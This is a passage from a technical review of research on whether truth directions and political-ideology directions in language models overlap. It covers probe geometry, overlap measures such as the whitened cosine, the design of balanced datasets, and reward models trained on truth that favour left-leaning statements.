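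Results on new data are a better argument for several dimensions. A probe trained on all the statements with a single left–right label did well on held-out statements from the same source but worse on statements from a political questionnaire and a media-bias test. The probes for separate dimensions stayed accurate on both. The single-label probe had apparently learned something specific to GPT-4o's statements.

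In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, Hu and colleagues found a smaller gap than Tam did between the mean difference and the linear probe. The mean difference classified 92% of statements correctly and the probe 96%, averaged over the four dimensions at the best layers. One reason may be that their left and right statements came from the same headlines, so the two sides differed less in topic and style than they do in tweets. Hu and colleagues also fitted each dimension separately, which would narrow the gap if Tam is right that partisanship has several dimensions. In the smallest Llama model the gap was larger, with 75% for the mean difference and 93% for the probe.

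In *Beyond the Surface*, Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025) examined how many axes models' political answers vary along. They asked instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B to respond to political statements, sometimes as a liberal or a conservative. The largest factor accounted for about 40% of the variation in the responses, so most of the variation lies outside the main axis, though some of it may be noise.

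Kabir and colleagues' main proposal was a measure called "ideological depth". A model has depth if it can take either political side without refusing to answer and if its activations contain a rich set of political features. Gemma refused less often than Llama and had 7.3 times as many active features per statement. However, that count includes every feature active on a political statement, political or not, and it comes from two different autoencoders. Even the features Kabir and colleagues selected for closer study were often uninformative. GPT-4o-mini tried to infer each statement's topic from descriptions of these features and could not assign one in 69% of cases for Llama and 39% for Gemma.

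Llama's low depth score is also hard to reconcile with Tam's AUROC of 0.935 in the same model. A model can evidently contain a strong linear signal for party and still refuse to argue for one side. The linear signal is the relevant part for comparing ideology with truth.

A left–right axis that predicts ideology in the United States may not do so elsewhere. Kim and colleagues applied their Llama 2 probes, trained on members of Congress, to 411 political parties in other countries. The overall correlation between the probes' predictions and the parties' left–right positions was 0.531. It was above 0.84 in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, but weak or even negative in some other countries.

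In the Brown University thesis *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Nourji (2026) trained new probes on 695 members of the European Parliament of 1999–2004, using scores computed from that parliament's votes with the NOMINATE method. The best heads reached 0.415 in Llama 2 7B, 0.458 in Qwen2.5 7B and 0.667 in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.83–0.88 for the US Congress of 2019–2021. The age of the data doesn't explain the difference, because probes for US Congresses from the same years reached 0.80–0.87. Nourji suggests that the models may have seen less English text about European politicians, or the European left–right divide may differ from the American one.

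The heads that best predicted American ideology also tended to best predict European ideology, with a correlation of 0.85 to 0.92 between the two rankings. Nourji takes this as evidence of partly shared structure, but it only shows that the same heads are informative. The American and European directions within a head could still be at right angles. The test on 411 parties is more direct because it reused the American direction itself. Its results suggest that this direction describes politics in English-speaking countries better than politics in general.

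Even within American politics, one direction may not capture every way models use ideology. *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Zhang, 2025) found that steering along the direction derived from Congress had a more consistent effect on how models judged bias in a text than on how they voted in a simulated election. Zhang concluded that models store ideology in several partly separate structures, but training to avoid political endorsements could also have affected the simulated votes.

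### What do the probes detect?

A probe that predicts ideology might be detecting a name, a topic, a writing style or a political position. Existing controls test for some of these possibilities much better than others.

Much of the probes' performance can be reproduced from politicians' names alone. Nourji replaced Kim and colleagues' prompt with one that only asked the model to reverse the characters in the politician's name. Probes trained on the resulting activations still reached correlations of 0.771 in Llama 2, 0.682 in Llama 3.1 and 0.692 in Qwen2.5. These are close to the 0.75 that party alone would give, so the models may simply be recalling which party a politician belongs to. The original prompt gave correlations 0.08 to 0.20 higher, and this difference is the better evidence that the models represent a political perspective.

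The transfer to news outlets doesn't remove this problem, because those prompts also consist of little more than a name. A model trained on many descriptions of Fox News as conservative could produce the same result. Zhang (2026), in a thesis that extends the earlier paper, proposes testing transfer in the opposite direction, by training a probe on party manifestos and checking whether it can identify politicians' parties from their names. Success would show that the signals in political text and in names have something in common.

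Tam's tweets contain real political language, but a probe could still use other shortcuts to classify them. If Republicans tweet more about the border and Democrats more about abortion, the probe can predict party from the topic without detecting a position. It might also recognise individual authors by habits such as a favourite slogan or hashtag. Each member probably wrote hundreds of the tweets, and Tam used cross-validation but doesn't mention keeping all of a member's tweets on the same side of the split. If they were on both sides, those habits could help the probe on tweets it had not seen.

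The most useful way to control for topic is to compare opposing statements about the same thing. Hu and colleagues did this with their headlines, and their probes were still highly accurate, so topic can't be the whole explanation. In a less systematic check that involved no politicians' names, Kim and colleagues had a model write essays on immigration and abortion and applied a probe to each token. Within one essay on immigration, the prediction was liberal while the model described the benefits and conservative while it described the problems.

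In that example, the model was setting out the arguments on both sides without endorsing either. The probe's output followed whichever side the text was presenting at that moment, so an ideology direction of this kind may not indicate anything about what the model would recommend, just as a truth probe's score may not match the model's answer.

Some political activations don't distinguish between the sides. Cintas and colleagues identified the entries of Llama 3 8B's last-layer activation that responded most to each of four political outlooks. The conservative and liberal sets overlapped the most. The shared entries may indicate that a statement is political, or that it expresses someone's opinions, without indicating which side it is on.

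Style is harder to rule out than topic. In the follow-up paper, Tam gave 84 prompts, on subjects ranging from abortion to cooking a steak, to the instruction-tuned Llama. The activations averaged 0.169 along the partisan direction, on the Republican side, although Tam judged the text the model then wrote to be balanced. Most of this score, 0.114, came from the autoencoder's constant term, which is the same for every prompt. The features added 0.041, and a single feature accounted for 79% of that.

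This feature's top tweets covered subjects as different as civil rights, Chinese military spending and fentanyl, but shared a format of numbered points, statistics and named sources. Eighteen of the top 20 were Republican. The instruction-tuned model tends to write in the same organised way, so its activations move slightly toward the Republican side whatever it is writing about. The shift is small, about 0.03, but it shows that Tam's partisan direction includes style as well as politics.

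The zero point of a probe therefore doesn't mark political neutrality. Similarly, Kim and colleagues' probes gave unprompted essays by all three models slightly conservative scores on average, whereas GPT-4o scored the same models' unsteered statements on the liberal side of its scale. The essays and statements came from different prompts, so the comparison is loose. Still, the difference between the scores of two texts on the same topic is more trustworthy than either score alone.

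A fuller control would vary position and style independently, with both left-wing and right-wing positions written as formal lists and as angry tweets. Hu and colleagues' dataset comes closest, since GPT-4o wrote both sides. But it wrote them from keywords such as "equality" and "market", which a probe could learn to detect. TwinViews-13k has the same limitation because it matches statements by topic but not by wording.

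Style could also affect the comparison with truth. Formal text with statistics and named sources may be more accurate than average in a model's training data, so the model could associate that style with truth. If one party also uses that style more often, the truth and partisan directions would overlap because of style, even if the model represented the parties' positions separately from truth.

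## How is overlap between two directions measured, and has it been measured here?

Style or something else may make the truth and ideology directions overlap. Researchers can measure the amount of overlap in several ways, which can give very different results for the same pair of probes.

### Plain cosine and chance

The plain cosine between directions u and v is u·v / (|u||v|). In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about ±0.016 (1/√4096). A cosine of 0.1 between the truth and ideology directions would therefore look like far more than chance.

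Random directions are too easy a baseline because activations vary much more along some directions than others. In the activations that Ying and colleagues took from Llama 3.3 70B, the variation was concentrated in fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192. A mean difference computed from meaningless labels will mostly lie in those dimensions. If the variation were spread evenly over 100 dimensions, two such differences would typically have a cosine of about 0.1.

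A permutation baseline can test whether the overlap is due to chance. A researcher shuffles the left and right labels, recomputes the ideology direction and its cosine with the truth direction, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If the real cosine is larger in absolute value than 99% of the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. If the data consist of matched pairs, as in TwinViews-13k, the labels should be shuffled within each pair so that both sides keep the same topics.

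The cosine between the two directions can exceed the baseline for reasons unrelated to truth or ideology. For example, if the true statements and the left-leaning ones are both longer than their counterparts, the two directions will share a length component, which will push the cosine above the baseline.

### Whitened cosine

Uneven variation causes a second problem, unrelated to chance, because two probes' scores can be correlated even when their plain cosine is 0. Suppose an activation consists of two uncorrelated numbers with variances 4 and 1, so the covariance matrix is Σ = diag(4, 1). If the truth probe has weights wₜ = (1, 2) and the ideology probe has weights wᵢ = (2, −1), their plain cosine is 0, because 1×2 + 2×(−1) = 0. But both probes give positive weight to the first number, which varies more, so their scores tend to rise and fall together.

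The whitened cosine, also called the Mahalanobis cosine, takes the variances into account:

cos_Σ(wₜ, wᵢ) = wₜᵀΣwᵢ / √((wₜᵀΣwₜ)(wᵢᵀΣwᵢ))

Here the numerator is 4×1×2 + 1×2×(−1) = 6. The two terms under the root are 8 and 17, so the whitened cosine is 6/√136, or about 0.51.

This number is the correlation between the two probes' scores. For a statement with activation x, the truth probe's score is wₜᵀx + bₜ and the ideology probe's score is wᵢᵀx + bᵢ. The constants bₜ and bᵢ don't affect covariance or variance, so the scores have covariance wₜᵀΣwᵢ and variances wₜᵀΣwₜ and wᵢᵀΣwᵢ. Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the variances gives the correlation, which is the formula above.

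The whitened cosine depends on which statements are used to estimate Σ. If the variances in the example were 1 and 4 instead of 4 and 1, the same two probes would have a whitened cosine of −0.51. A whitened cosine computed on sentences about cities could therefore be wrong for claims about taxes, and could even have the wrong sign.

The whitened cosine is a better predictor of whether a probe will transfer than the plain cosine. When Ying and colleagues compared truth probes from different domains, the whitened cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer, while the plain cosine explained 56%. The plain cosine was near zero for most pairs of domains, whether or not the probes transferred. It did not distinguish a probe trained on definitions, which had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts, from one trained on sycophantic lies, which had an AUROC of 0.60 on definitions.

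Two probes can have similar weights on the dimension that varies most and still have a plain cosine near zero, because their weights on thousands of nearly constant dimensions are unrelated. Suppose each probe has a weight of 1 on a shared dimension, and the squares of its other weights add up to 9, all on dimensions that the other probe doesn't use. The plain cosine is 1/10. If the shared dimension has a variance of 100 and each of the others has a variance of 1, the whitened cosine is 100/109, or about 0.92.

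Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, extended the test to 24 datasets, including gender classification and general language tasks, and to two smaller models. The whitened cosine explained more than 93% of the variation in every condition, while the plain cosine explained between 6% and 72%.

They also proved why the relationship is so close. Let s be the distance between the two classes' average scores, in units of the standard deviation within a class. If scores are normally distributed and the classes are equal in size, the AUROC is Φ(s/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The whitened cosine with a probe trained on the test labels approaches s/√(4 + s²) when those labels are very easy to separate. Both curves flatten as s grows, so the AUROC plotted against the whitened cosine is nearly a straight line, with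 a slope of about 0.56 in the middle. If a truth probe had a whitened cosine of 0.2 with an ideology probe, it should separate left from right with an AUROC of about 0.61.

Party labels may be too hard to separate for this rule to work well. In Tam's tweets, the average scores of the two parties were 1.94 standard deviations apart, whereas the datasets in the proof's empirical tests all had a separation above 20. Putting 1.94 into the full formula lowers the predicted AUROC from 0.61 to 0.58. The rule also works less well if one class is much larger than the other or if the reference direction is a mean difference. With a mean difference, the whitened cosine explained 79% of the variation.

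### Cross-prediction

Researchers can also measure overlap without geometry, by testing the truth probe on left-leaning and right-leaning statements and the ideology probe on true and false ones. The two tests can disagree. Suppose a researcher trains an ideology probe on claims of which the left-leaning ones are more often true. The probe may learn to rely on truth, and it will then tend to score true statements about cities as more left-leaning than false ones. A truth probe trained on those city statements might still fail to separate left-leaning from right-leaning statements about family leave. Reporting only one of the tests would therefore overstate or understate the overlap.

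A permutation test works here as well, but in a large dataset it can distinguish even trivial overlap from chance. With the 13,855 pairs in TwinViews-13k, shuffled labels would nearly always give an AUROC within about 0.01 of 0.5. If a truth probe reached 0.52, the result would almost certainly not be due to chance, but the overlap would be tiny.

### Comparing subspaces

If truth has both a general and a polarity-sensitive direction and ideology has several dimensions, a single angle can't describe their overlap. Principal angles extend the cosine comparison to subspaces. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest such angle when each direction must also be perpendicular to the one already chosen from its subspace, and so on. If the columns of matrices A and B are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the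 two subspaces, the singular values of AᵀB are the cosines of the principal angles.

The smallest angle between two subspaces can be small by chance, because it comes from the best-matching pair of directions among many. Two random 10-dimensional subspaces of a 200-dimensional space will usually contain a pair of directions with a cosine of around 0.4. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how a Llama model adds numbers to cyclic concepts, therefore averages the cosines of all the principal angles. It compares this average with the same measure for 1,000 pairs of random subspaces of the same size.

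*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a fuller procedure that would also suit truth and ideology. The researchers studied two concepts, how well calibrated a model is and how confident it says it is. They found ten directions for each by repeatedly fitting a regression and removing the direction it used. The angles between the two resulting subspaces were almost as large as those between random subspaces. The researchers then removed one concept's ten directions and measured how well the activations still predicted the other concept. As a control, they measured the same thing after removing the predicted concept's own directions.

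Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) applied a similar measure to political leaning, but not to truth, in *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces*. For each concept, they found the 20 directions along which opposing statements vary most. To compare two concepts, they averaged the squared cosines of the principal angles between the subspaces these directions span. The average is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 for identical ones. The table shows averages across layers for five instruction-tuned models.

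| Model | Political leaning and sentiment | Political leaning and depression | Sentiment and depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.154 | 0.163 | 0.321 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.134 | 0.143 | 0.300 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.169 | 0.182 | 0.332 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.096 | 0.108 | 0.318 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.035 | 0.042 | 0.221 |

Sentiment and depression overlap most, which makes sense because both involve negative feelings. The political overlaps are harder to interpret. Random 20-dimensional subspaces in Llama 3.1 8B would have an overlap of 20/4096, or about 0.005, so 0.1 is well above that baseline. But the 20 directions also include variation in topic and wording, some of which probably appears in any collection of English sentences. A comparison with an unrelated concept, such as whether a sentence is about cooking, would show how much of the 0.1 is related to politics. If truth and ideology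 had an overlap of 0.1, the same comparison would be needed.

### Why the labels have to be balanced

None of these measures can separate overlap in the model from overlap in the dataset. The whitened cosine shows this exactly in one case.

A least-squares probe chooses w and b to minimize the average of (wᵀx + b − y)², where x is the model's activations and y is the label, such as 1 for true and 0 for false. A concept is perfectly linearly readable if some weighted sum of the activations, plus a constant, equals its label for every statement. The smallest possible error is then zero, and the probe's scores, wᵀx + b, equal the labels. The whitened cosine between two probes is the correlation between their scores. If truth and ideology are both perfectly readable, it therefore equals the correlation between their labels in the dataset, whatever the angle between the concepts in the model.

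In the earlier example, the toy model stores truth and ideology at right angles, and 70% of the left-leaning political claims and 30% of the right-leaning ones are true. With equal numbers of claims from each side, the truth and ideology labels have a correlation of 0.4, so the least-squares probes have a whitened cosine of 0.4. Their plain cosine is 0, because each probe uses only its own axis. The plain cosine between the two mean differences is 0.69, because each difference is 1 along its own axis and 0.4 along the other. Someone could report any of these three numbers as the overlap between truth and ideology, but the 0.4 and the 0.69 come entirely from the choice of claims.

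Small datasets make this worse. If there are fewer statements than dimensions, a least-squares probe can usually fit any labels perfectly, including random ones. On the statements used for fitting, the whitened cosine will then equal the label correlation even if the activations contain no information about either concept. Researchers should compute the whitened cosine on statements that were not used to fit either probe.

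In the extreme case, two labels agree on every statement used for fitting, and the data cannot show which one the probe has learned. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, models played a game in which they were supposed to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. In conversations with the ally, the true answer was always the expected answer. In a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, a truth probe fitted only to those conversations had an AUROC of 0.006 for truth in conversations with the rival. A probe fitted to both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000, though it also had about twice as many examples. A truth probe trained on political claims would have the same problem if all the true ones favoured one party.

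The remedy is a balanced set of claims, with equal numbers in each of four cells.

| | Welcome to the left | Welcome to the right |
|---|---|---|
| True | The share of Americans without health insurance fell between 2010 and 2016. | More murders in the United States involve handguns than rifles. |
| False | More murders in the United States involve rifles than handguns. | The share of Americans without health insurance rose between 2010 and 2016. |

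The insurance claims are about whether the Affordable Care Act worked, and the gun claims are about whether a ban on semi-automatic rifles would prevent many murders. Within each topic, reversing the claim changes both whether it is true and which political side would welcome it. Truth and ideology would therefore be perfectly correlated if every topic were like health insurance, and perfectly anticorrelated if every topic were like the gun example. Including equal numbers of both kinds brings the correlation to zero.

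Exaggerating a true claim can make it false without changing which side would welcome it. For example, the left might welcome the false claim that fewer than 1% of Americans lacked insurance in 2016, and the right might welcome the false claim that nobody in the country was murdered with a rifle in 2019. But if all the false claims were exaggerations, a probe could succeed by detecting extreme numbers, so a good dataset would also include false claims that aren't exaggerated. Researchers would also have to check that the model knows the facts and ask people from both parties which claims they welcome.

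In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), 412 American adults each rated their trust in eight political headlines, balanced by truth and political leaning, before checking them with chatbots. Researchers could give a model similar headlines and record its activations instead of trust ratings.

Truth and ideology labels are uncorrelated in a balanced set of claims. If least-squares probes trained on that set fit both labels perfectly, the whitened cosine between them has to be zero, so a result of zero would not be evidence about the model. A better test is to train the truth probe on uncontroversial facts and the ideology probe on opposing policy opinions, and use the balanced claims only to compare the probes' scores. The correlation between those scores then doesn't have to be zero. If the truth probe still scores one side's claims higher, it can't be because more of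 them are true, since the set is balanced.

The plain cosine between mean differences doesn't have this limitation. Suppose a model adds one vector for truth and another for ideology, at 60° to each other. In a balanced set where topic and wording are balanced too, the mean differences will have a cosine of 0.5, which is the cosine of 60°.

### Directions for reading and directions for steering

The covariance Σ also explains why probe weights and mean differences can give different angles between truth and ideology. For a least-squares probe with weights w, the mean difference points along Σw, which can be a different direction from w.

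In the example with Σ = diag(4, 1), the truth weights (1, 2) correspond to a mean difference along (4, 2), and the ideology weights (2, −1) correspond to one along (8, −1). The weights are at right angles, but the mean differences have a cosine of 0.83. Adding (8, −1) to an activation changes the truth probe's score by 1×8 + 2×(−1) = 6, which is also the numerator of the whitened cosine. The whitened cosine therefore indicates how far steering along the ideology mean difference will shift the truth probe's score. Steering along the ideology probe's weights would leave that score unchanged.

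The steering experiments on truthfulness suggest that steering along the probe's weights is often a weaker way to change what a model does. When Sadeghi and Becker added sentiment and more layers, the best steering direction was still closer to the mean difference than the best probe was in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. They didn't test ideology. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27–56% more strongly than the mean difference, but the advantage shrank or disappeared when they used the same kind of text for fitting and steering.

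A study of truth and ideology should therefore report both kinds of angle. The whitened cosine between probes is the relevant one for checking whether a truth detector is politically biased. The angle between mean differences is more informative for steering a model's politics, along with the effect of steering on the truth probe's score. None of these measurements can show whether the model's factual answers will change.

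### The missing measurement

No study published by early December 2026 appears to have fitted a truth direction and an ideology direction in the same model and reported their overlap, though several have come close.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IDEEA*, computed both truth and political directions in Llama 3 8B, but did not compare the two sets. They wanted to improve steering by choosing a different direction depending on the input, and they compared steering methods on each task separately. The truth directions came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and the political directions came from TwinViews-13k. With the better of their two methods for each task, the score for answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 0.69 to 0.82, and the rate of turning left-leaning opinions into right-leaning ones rose from 12% to 51%.

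Their set-up also makes overlap hard to measure, because they steered only the attention heads whose activations best predicted the concept, and these may not be the same heads for truth and for politics. The angle between two directions is meaningful only if both are in the same head or both are in the residual stream at the same layer. If the selected heads were mostly different for the two concepts, that would itself be evidence of separation, although the heads' outputs could still overlap in the residual stream.

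Other studies examined political directions or truth directions but did not compare the two. Tam scored 84 prompts along the partisan direction, including some about science and history, such as "Evolution by natural selection is...". But these are unfinished sentences, neither true nor false, so they can't show whether the direction separates true statements from false ones. Hu and colleagues correlated only political directions with one another. Ying and colleagues compared truth directions across many domains, but did not include politics.

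Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee came closest to cross-prediction when they applied truth probes to contested claims, but they did not balance those claims for truth. Fulay and colleagues linked truth and political leaning only through reward scores, which don't give the angle between two directions.

The missing experiment would be cheap to run because Llama 3.1 8B, TwinViews-13k and suitable factual statements are all public. The main work would be writing and checking a few hundred claims for the four cells. Until someone does this, the size of the overlap is unknown. The worked example, where the plain cosine is zero, shows why a single reported angle would not be enough to determine it.

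## Do reward models trained on truth favour left-leaning statements?

In 2024, Fulay and colleagues trained reward models only on truthfulness and then tested them on politics. Earlier work had found that language models moved to the left during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning usually rewards helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness together, so it was unclear which of these caused the shift. The experiment isolates the effect of truthfulness, but reward scores can't be used to calculate the missing angle between the truth and political directions inside a model.

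### The 2024 experiment

A reward model gives each text a score, called a reward. It learns from pairs of texts in which one is labelled as better. If texts A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, the model's probability of preferring A is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Training raises the probability of preferring the text labelled as better, which in this experiment was the true one.

Fulay and colleagues used four datasets of true and false text. FEVER has claims about people, films and other subjects with Wikipedia pages, such as the true "Usain Bolt is a person who sprints" and the false "Usain Bolt is incapable of competing in sports". SciQ covers science, and TruthfulQA has questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception. GPT-4 and Gemini wrote the fourth dataset, a set of 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods.

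Fulay and colleagues built their reward models from Pythia, a family of open models whose pre-training text is public. They used base models with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, none of which had been trained on human preferences. For each of the 12 combinations of three model sizes and four datasets, they trained five reward models, each on a different random 80% of the data.

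They then used each reward model to score every statement in TwinViews-13k, which GPT-3.5 Turbo had written in batches of 50 pairs. In 11 of the 12 cases, left-leaning statements had a higher average reward than right-leaning statements. The 12 cases are not independent, because all the models learned from the same pre-training text and scored the same statements. If the right-leaning statements had some flaw that lowers rewards, it could affect every case.

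The gap usually grew with model size. The Pythia models share their pre-training data, which makes the comparison fairly clean, but Fulay and colleagues didn't train them all the same way. They retrained all the weights of the smallest model, but for the larger two they used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. They also plotted the gaps in raw reward, so the political gap may have widened because larger models separated true from false more confidently and spread all their scores further apart.

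Three existing reward models, which other developers had trained on human preferences, also favoured left-leaning statements. These were from OpenAssistant, RAFT and UltraRM, and the gap again grew with model size. The effect of size cannot be isolated here, because the models also differ in training data and method. UltraRM, the largest at 13 billion parameters, leaned furthest left, but that could be because of the preferences it learned from. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) compared chat models' answers with the positions of German parties and also found that larger models leaned further left.

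### Two controls

If the truthfulness datasets contained political claims, the reward models could have learned a political preference directly. Fulay and colleagues searched for such claims with a list of keywords and checked the matches by hand. About 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of each of the other datasets was political. One question asked what was mainly to blame for recent global warming, and the correct answer was human actions. Fulay and colleagues removed this material before training, so the 11 out of 12 result comes from the cleaned data.

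The reward models might also have learned from wording. If false statements and right-leaning statements both contain "not" more often, a model that has learned to score statements with "not" lower will favour the left. Fulay and colleagues tested this with a simple classifier that counts single words and sequences of two or three words in the true and false text. The classifier uses only these counts, so if it also favours the left, wording alone could explain the lean.

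On the facts that GPT-4 and Gemini wrote, the simple classifier showed a political pattern similar to that of the neural models, so wording alone may explain the pattern there. On the other three datasets, the classifier's preferences had no clear relation to those of the neural models. Those three datasets leave nine cases, at least eight of which favour the left.

### Which topics lean which way

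The lean varies widely by topic. Fulay and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts a statement's reward from the model, the topic and the statement's political side, and adjusts the effect of political side for each topic. For the truth-trained models, the main effect of being right-leaning is −0.050. Adding a topic's adjustment to this number gives the reward gap between right- and left-leaning statements on that topic. For labour unions, the adjustment is −0.182, so the gap is −0.232.

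The table gives these sums for nine of the 15 topics. Negative sums indicate a left lean, and positive sums indicate a right lean. The two columns use different reward scales, so only their signs and rankings are comparable.

| Topic | Truth-trained models | Off-the-shelf models |
|---|---|---|
| Labour unions | −0.23 | −0.67 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.12 | −0.54 |
| Renewable energy | −0.11 | −0.86 |
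| Immigration | −0.10 | −0.35 |
| Climate change | −0.07 | −1.37 |
| Healthcare | +0.02 | −0.54 |
| Education | +0.02 | −0.41 |
| Taxation | +0.03 | +0.13 |
| Death penalty | +0.15 | −0.48 |

The truth-trained models favour right-leaning statements on five of the 15 topics, though the gap is close to zero on healthcare, education and higher education. Off-the-shelf models favour right-leaning statements only on taxation.

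Fulay and colleagues name climate as one of the topics where the left-leaning position does especially well, but their results support this only for the off-the-shelf models, where climate has the largest gap of any topic. For the truth-trained models, the climate adjustment is −0.016 with a standard error of 0.022, which is not statistically significant. These models still favour the left on climate, but there is no evidence that they do so more than the main effect predicts.

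The typical gap is also small. The preference formula converts a reward difference of 0.05 into a 51% probability that the model prefers the left-leaning statement. The probability for labour unions is 56%. These percentages come from averages over all 12 cases, so a single model could have a stronger preference.

The political lean of off-the-shelf reward models varies by topic in a different way from that of truth-trained ones. The correlation between their adjustments across the 15 topics is only about 0.16. The two leans may therefore have different causes, although with so few topics and noisy estimates this is only suggestive.

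### What a reward reveals about activations

A standard reward model computes its score from the final-layer activation h at the last token of the text. The score is w·h + b, the same form as a linear probe's, and training on true and false text makes w a kind of truth probe. Scoring TwinViews-13k with this reward model is therefore similar to cross-prediction.

If h_L and h_R are the average activations for left-leaning and right-leaning statements, the gap in average reward is w·(h_L − h_R), because the constant b cancels. The vector h_L − h_R is the mean-difference ideology direction. A left lean therefore means that this direction points partly the same way as w, at least in the final layer of the reward model. The gap alone doesn't give the cosine between the two vectors, because the gap also depends on their lengths.

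The main difference from an ordinary probe, which is trained on a fixed model, is that fine-tuning changed the activations as well as w. It could have rearranged the model's representations to separate true from false text, and the left–right difference may have moved in the process. An overlap in the reward model therefore need not have existed in the original Pythia model.

Fine-tuning can change how a model's truth direction relates to its other directions. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (AlDahoul and Zaki, 2026) studied how OLMo-2 32B judges claims by people in different jobs. In the base model, the direction from higher-status to lower-status jobs had a cosine of −0.24 with the direction from true to false, so a lower-status job pushed the model slightly toward "true". This relationship was gone after the first stage of fine-tuning, although a probe could still identify the type of job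 almost perfectly. As a result, the model's judgements changed by less than one percentage point.

Fulay and colleagues could have kept the Pythia activations fixed and trained only w. If the left lean had remained, that would have been direct evidence of overlap in the base model. Otherwise, the lean would have had to come from the fine-tuning.

### Possible sources of the lean

Some of the lean could reflect facts, if the evidence favours the left on more of the factual claims in TwinViews-13k. If so, the gaps should be largest on topics where scientists largely agree and one party disputes the findings. Climate is such a topic, but its gap is less than a third of the gap for labour unions, where much of the dispute is about values. Scoring only the normative statements would test this explanation better.

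The models may instead have learned to reward a particular tone. The false statements in FEVER often say that someone "refused" to do something, was "incapable" of it or had "only ever" done something else. Many right-leaning statements in TwinViews-13k are also negative or restrictive, such as claims that LGBTQ+ rights "undermine" traditional values and that spending on public transport should be "minimized". The word-counting classifier rules out shared words as the explanation but not shared tone, because it can't learn anything about "undermine" unless the word appears in its training data. A language model can treat "undermine" and "refused" as similarly negative, so training it to give low scores to "refused" can also lower its scores for "undermine".

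Similarly, many falsehoods in SciQ are odd as well as false. In one, "protective energy" from a warm cola melts ice, where the true version has "thermal energy". A reward model can give that sentence a low score for its odd wording alone. Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that their reward models may have learned such features of the datasets instead of truth. Reward models in general are prone to this. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five high-quality ones in *One Bias After Another* and found that length, overconfidence and the style of particular language models still affected the scores.

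The test statements are another possible source of the lean, because GPT-3.5 wrote them all. If it wrote more appealing statements for one side, a reward model could respond to the quality of the writing. Fulay and colleagues write that they told GPT-3.5 to keep the two sides similar in style and length, but the prompt in their appendix contains no such instruction. When they used a small Gemma model to classify the statements, it gave the left-leaning ones an average probability of 0.81 of being liberal, but the right-leaning ones an average probability of only 0.65 of being conservative. Some right-leaning statements, such as one about parents' freedom to choose early education, express a conservative position in language more typical of the left. This could make the measured lean either larger or smaller.

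Results differ on questions written by people. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven off-the-shelf reward models, including UltraRM, on 493 questions from Pew opinion surveys. The method converts the rewards for the possible answers into probabilities and compares these with how various groups of Americans answered. On average, the models were closest to people from the South with less formal education, which is not an obviously left-leaning group. This doesn't contradict the TwinViews-13k result, because the method measures how closely a model's spread of probabilities matches a group's answers, rather than which answer the model prefers. A reward model that gives every answer nearly the same score will be closest to whichever group is most evenly divided, even if it slightly prefers the left-leaning answer each time.

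Pre-training could also have linked truth with left-leaning positions before any reward training. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) classified about 175,000 documents from The Pile, the collection of text Pythia learned from, and found that 4.5% leaned left and 1.7% leaned right. This imbalance isn't enough on its own to create the link. On Ravfogel and colleagues' account of how truth directions form, the link would depend on which claims appear alongside plain facts, and those claims could favour either side whatever the totals. Pythia's own opinions are also hard to establish. The 12-billion-parameter version gave many invalid answers to policy questions, and its positions did not correlate significantly with those in The Pile.

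There is better evidence that reward models inherit preferences of some kind. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. When scoring answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Llama versions gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, and the Gemma versions to words about love and friendship. The same difference was present in the pre-trained models. Roughly 100,000 training pairs were needed to mostly remove it, and a similar difference between Qwen and the other two persisted even then. The generated dataset in the truth experiment had only about 2,000 true statements to pair with false ones, so it probably left most of Pythia's existing associations in place. However, Christian and colleagues did not test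 for a preference between left and right, or train on truth.

These explanations are compatible, and the 2024 experiment can't show how much each contributes. One useful control would be to train the same models to prefer false text. If the lean depends on the truth labels, the models should then favour right-leaning statements. If they still favour left-leaning ones, the cause is something else, perhaps the test statements or the base model. Testing the models on statements written by people on the left and the right would help to show which of those two is responsible.

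As of early December 2026, no one appears to have repeated the experiment on truth-trained reward models, with or without these changes. The result is therefore based on one family of base models from 2023 and one set of machine-written statements.

### Does an honest model have to lean left?

In *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, Hagendorff (2025) uses the experiment to support a much broader claim. Developers commonly train models to be helpful, harmless and honest. Hagendorff argues that a model with these qualities must lean left, and that researchers who treat the lean as a defect are in effect arguing against alignment.

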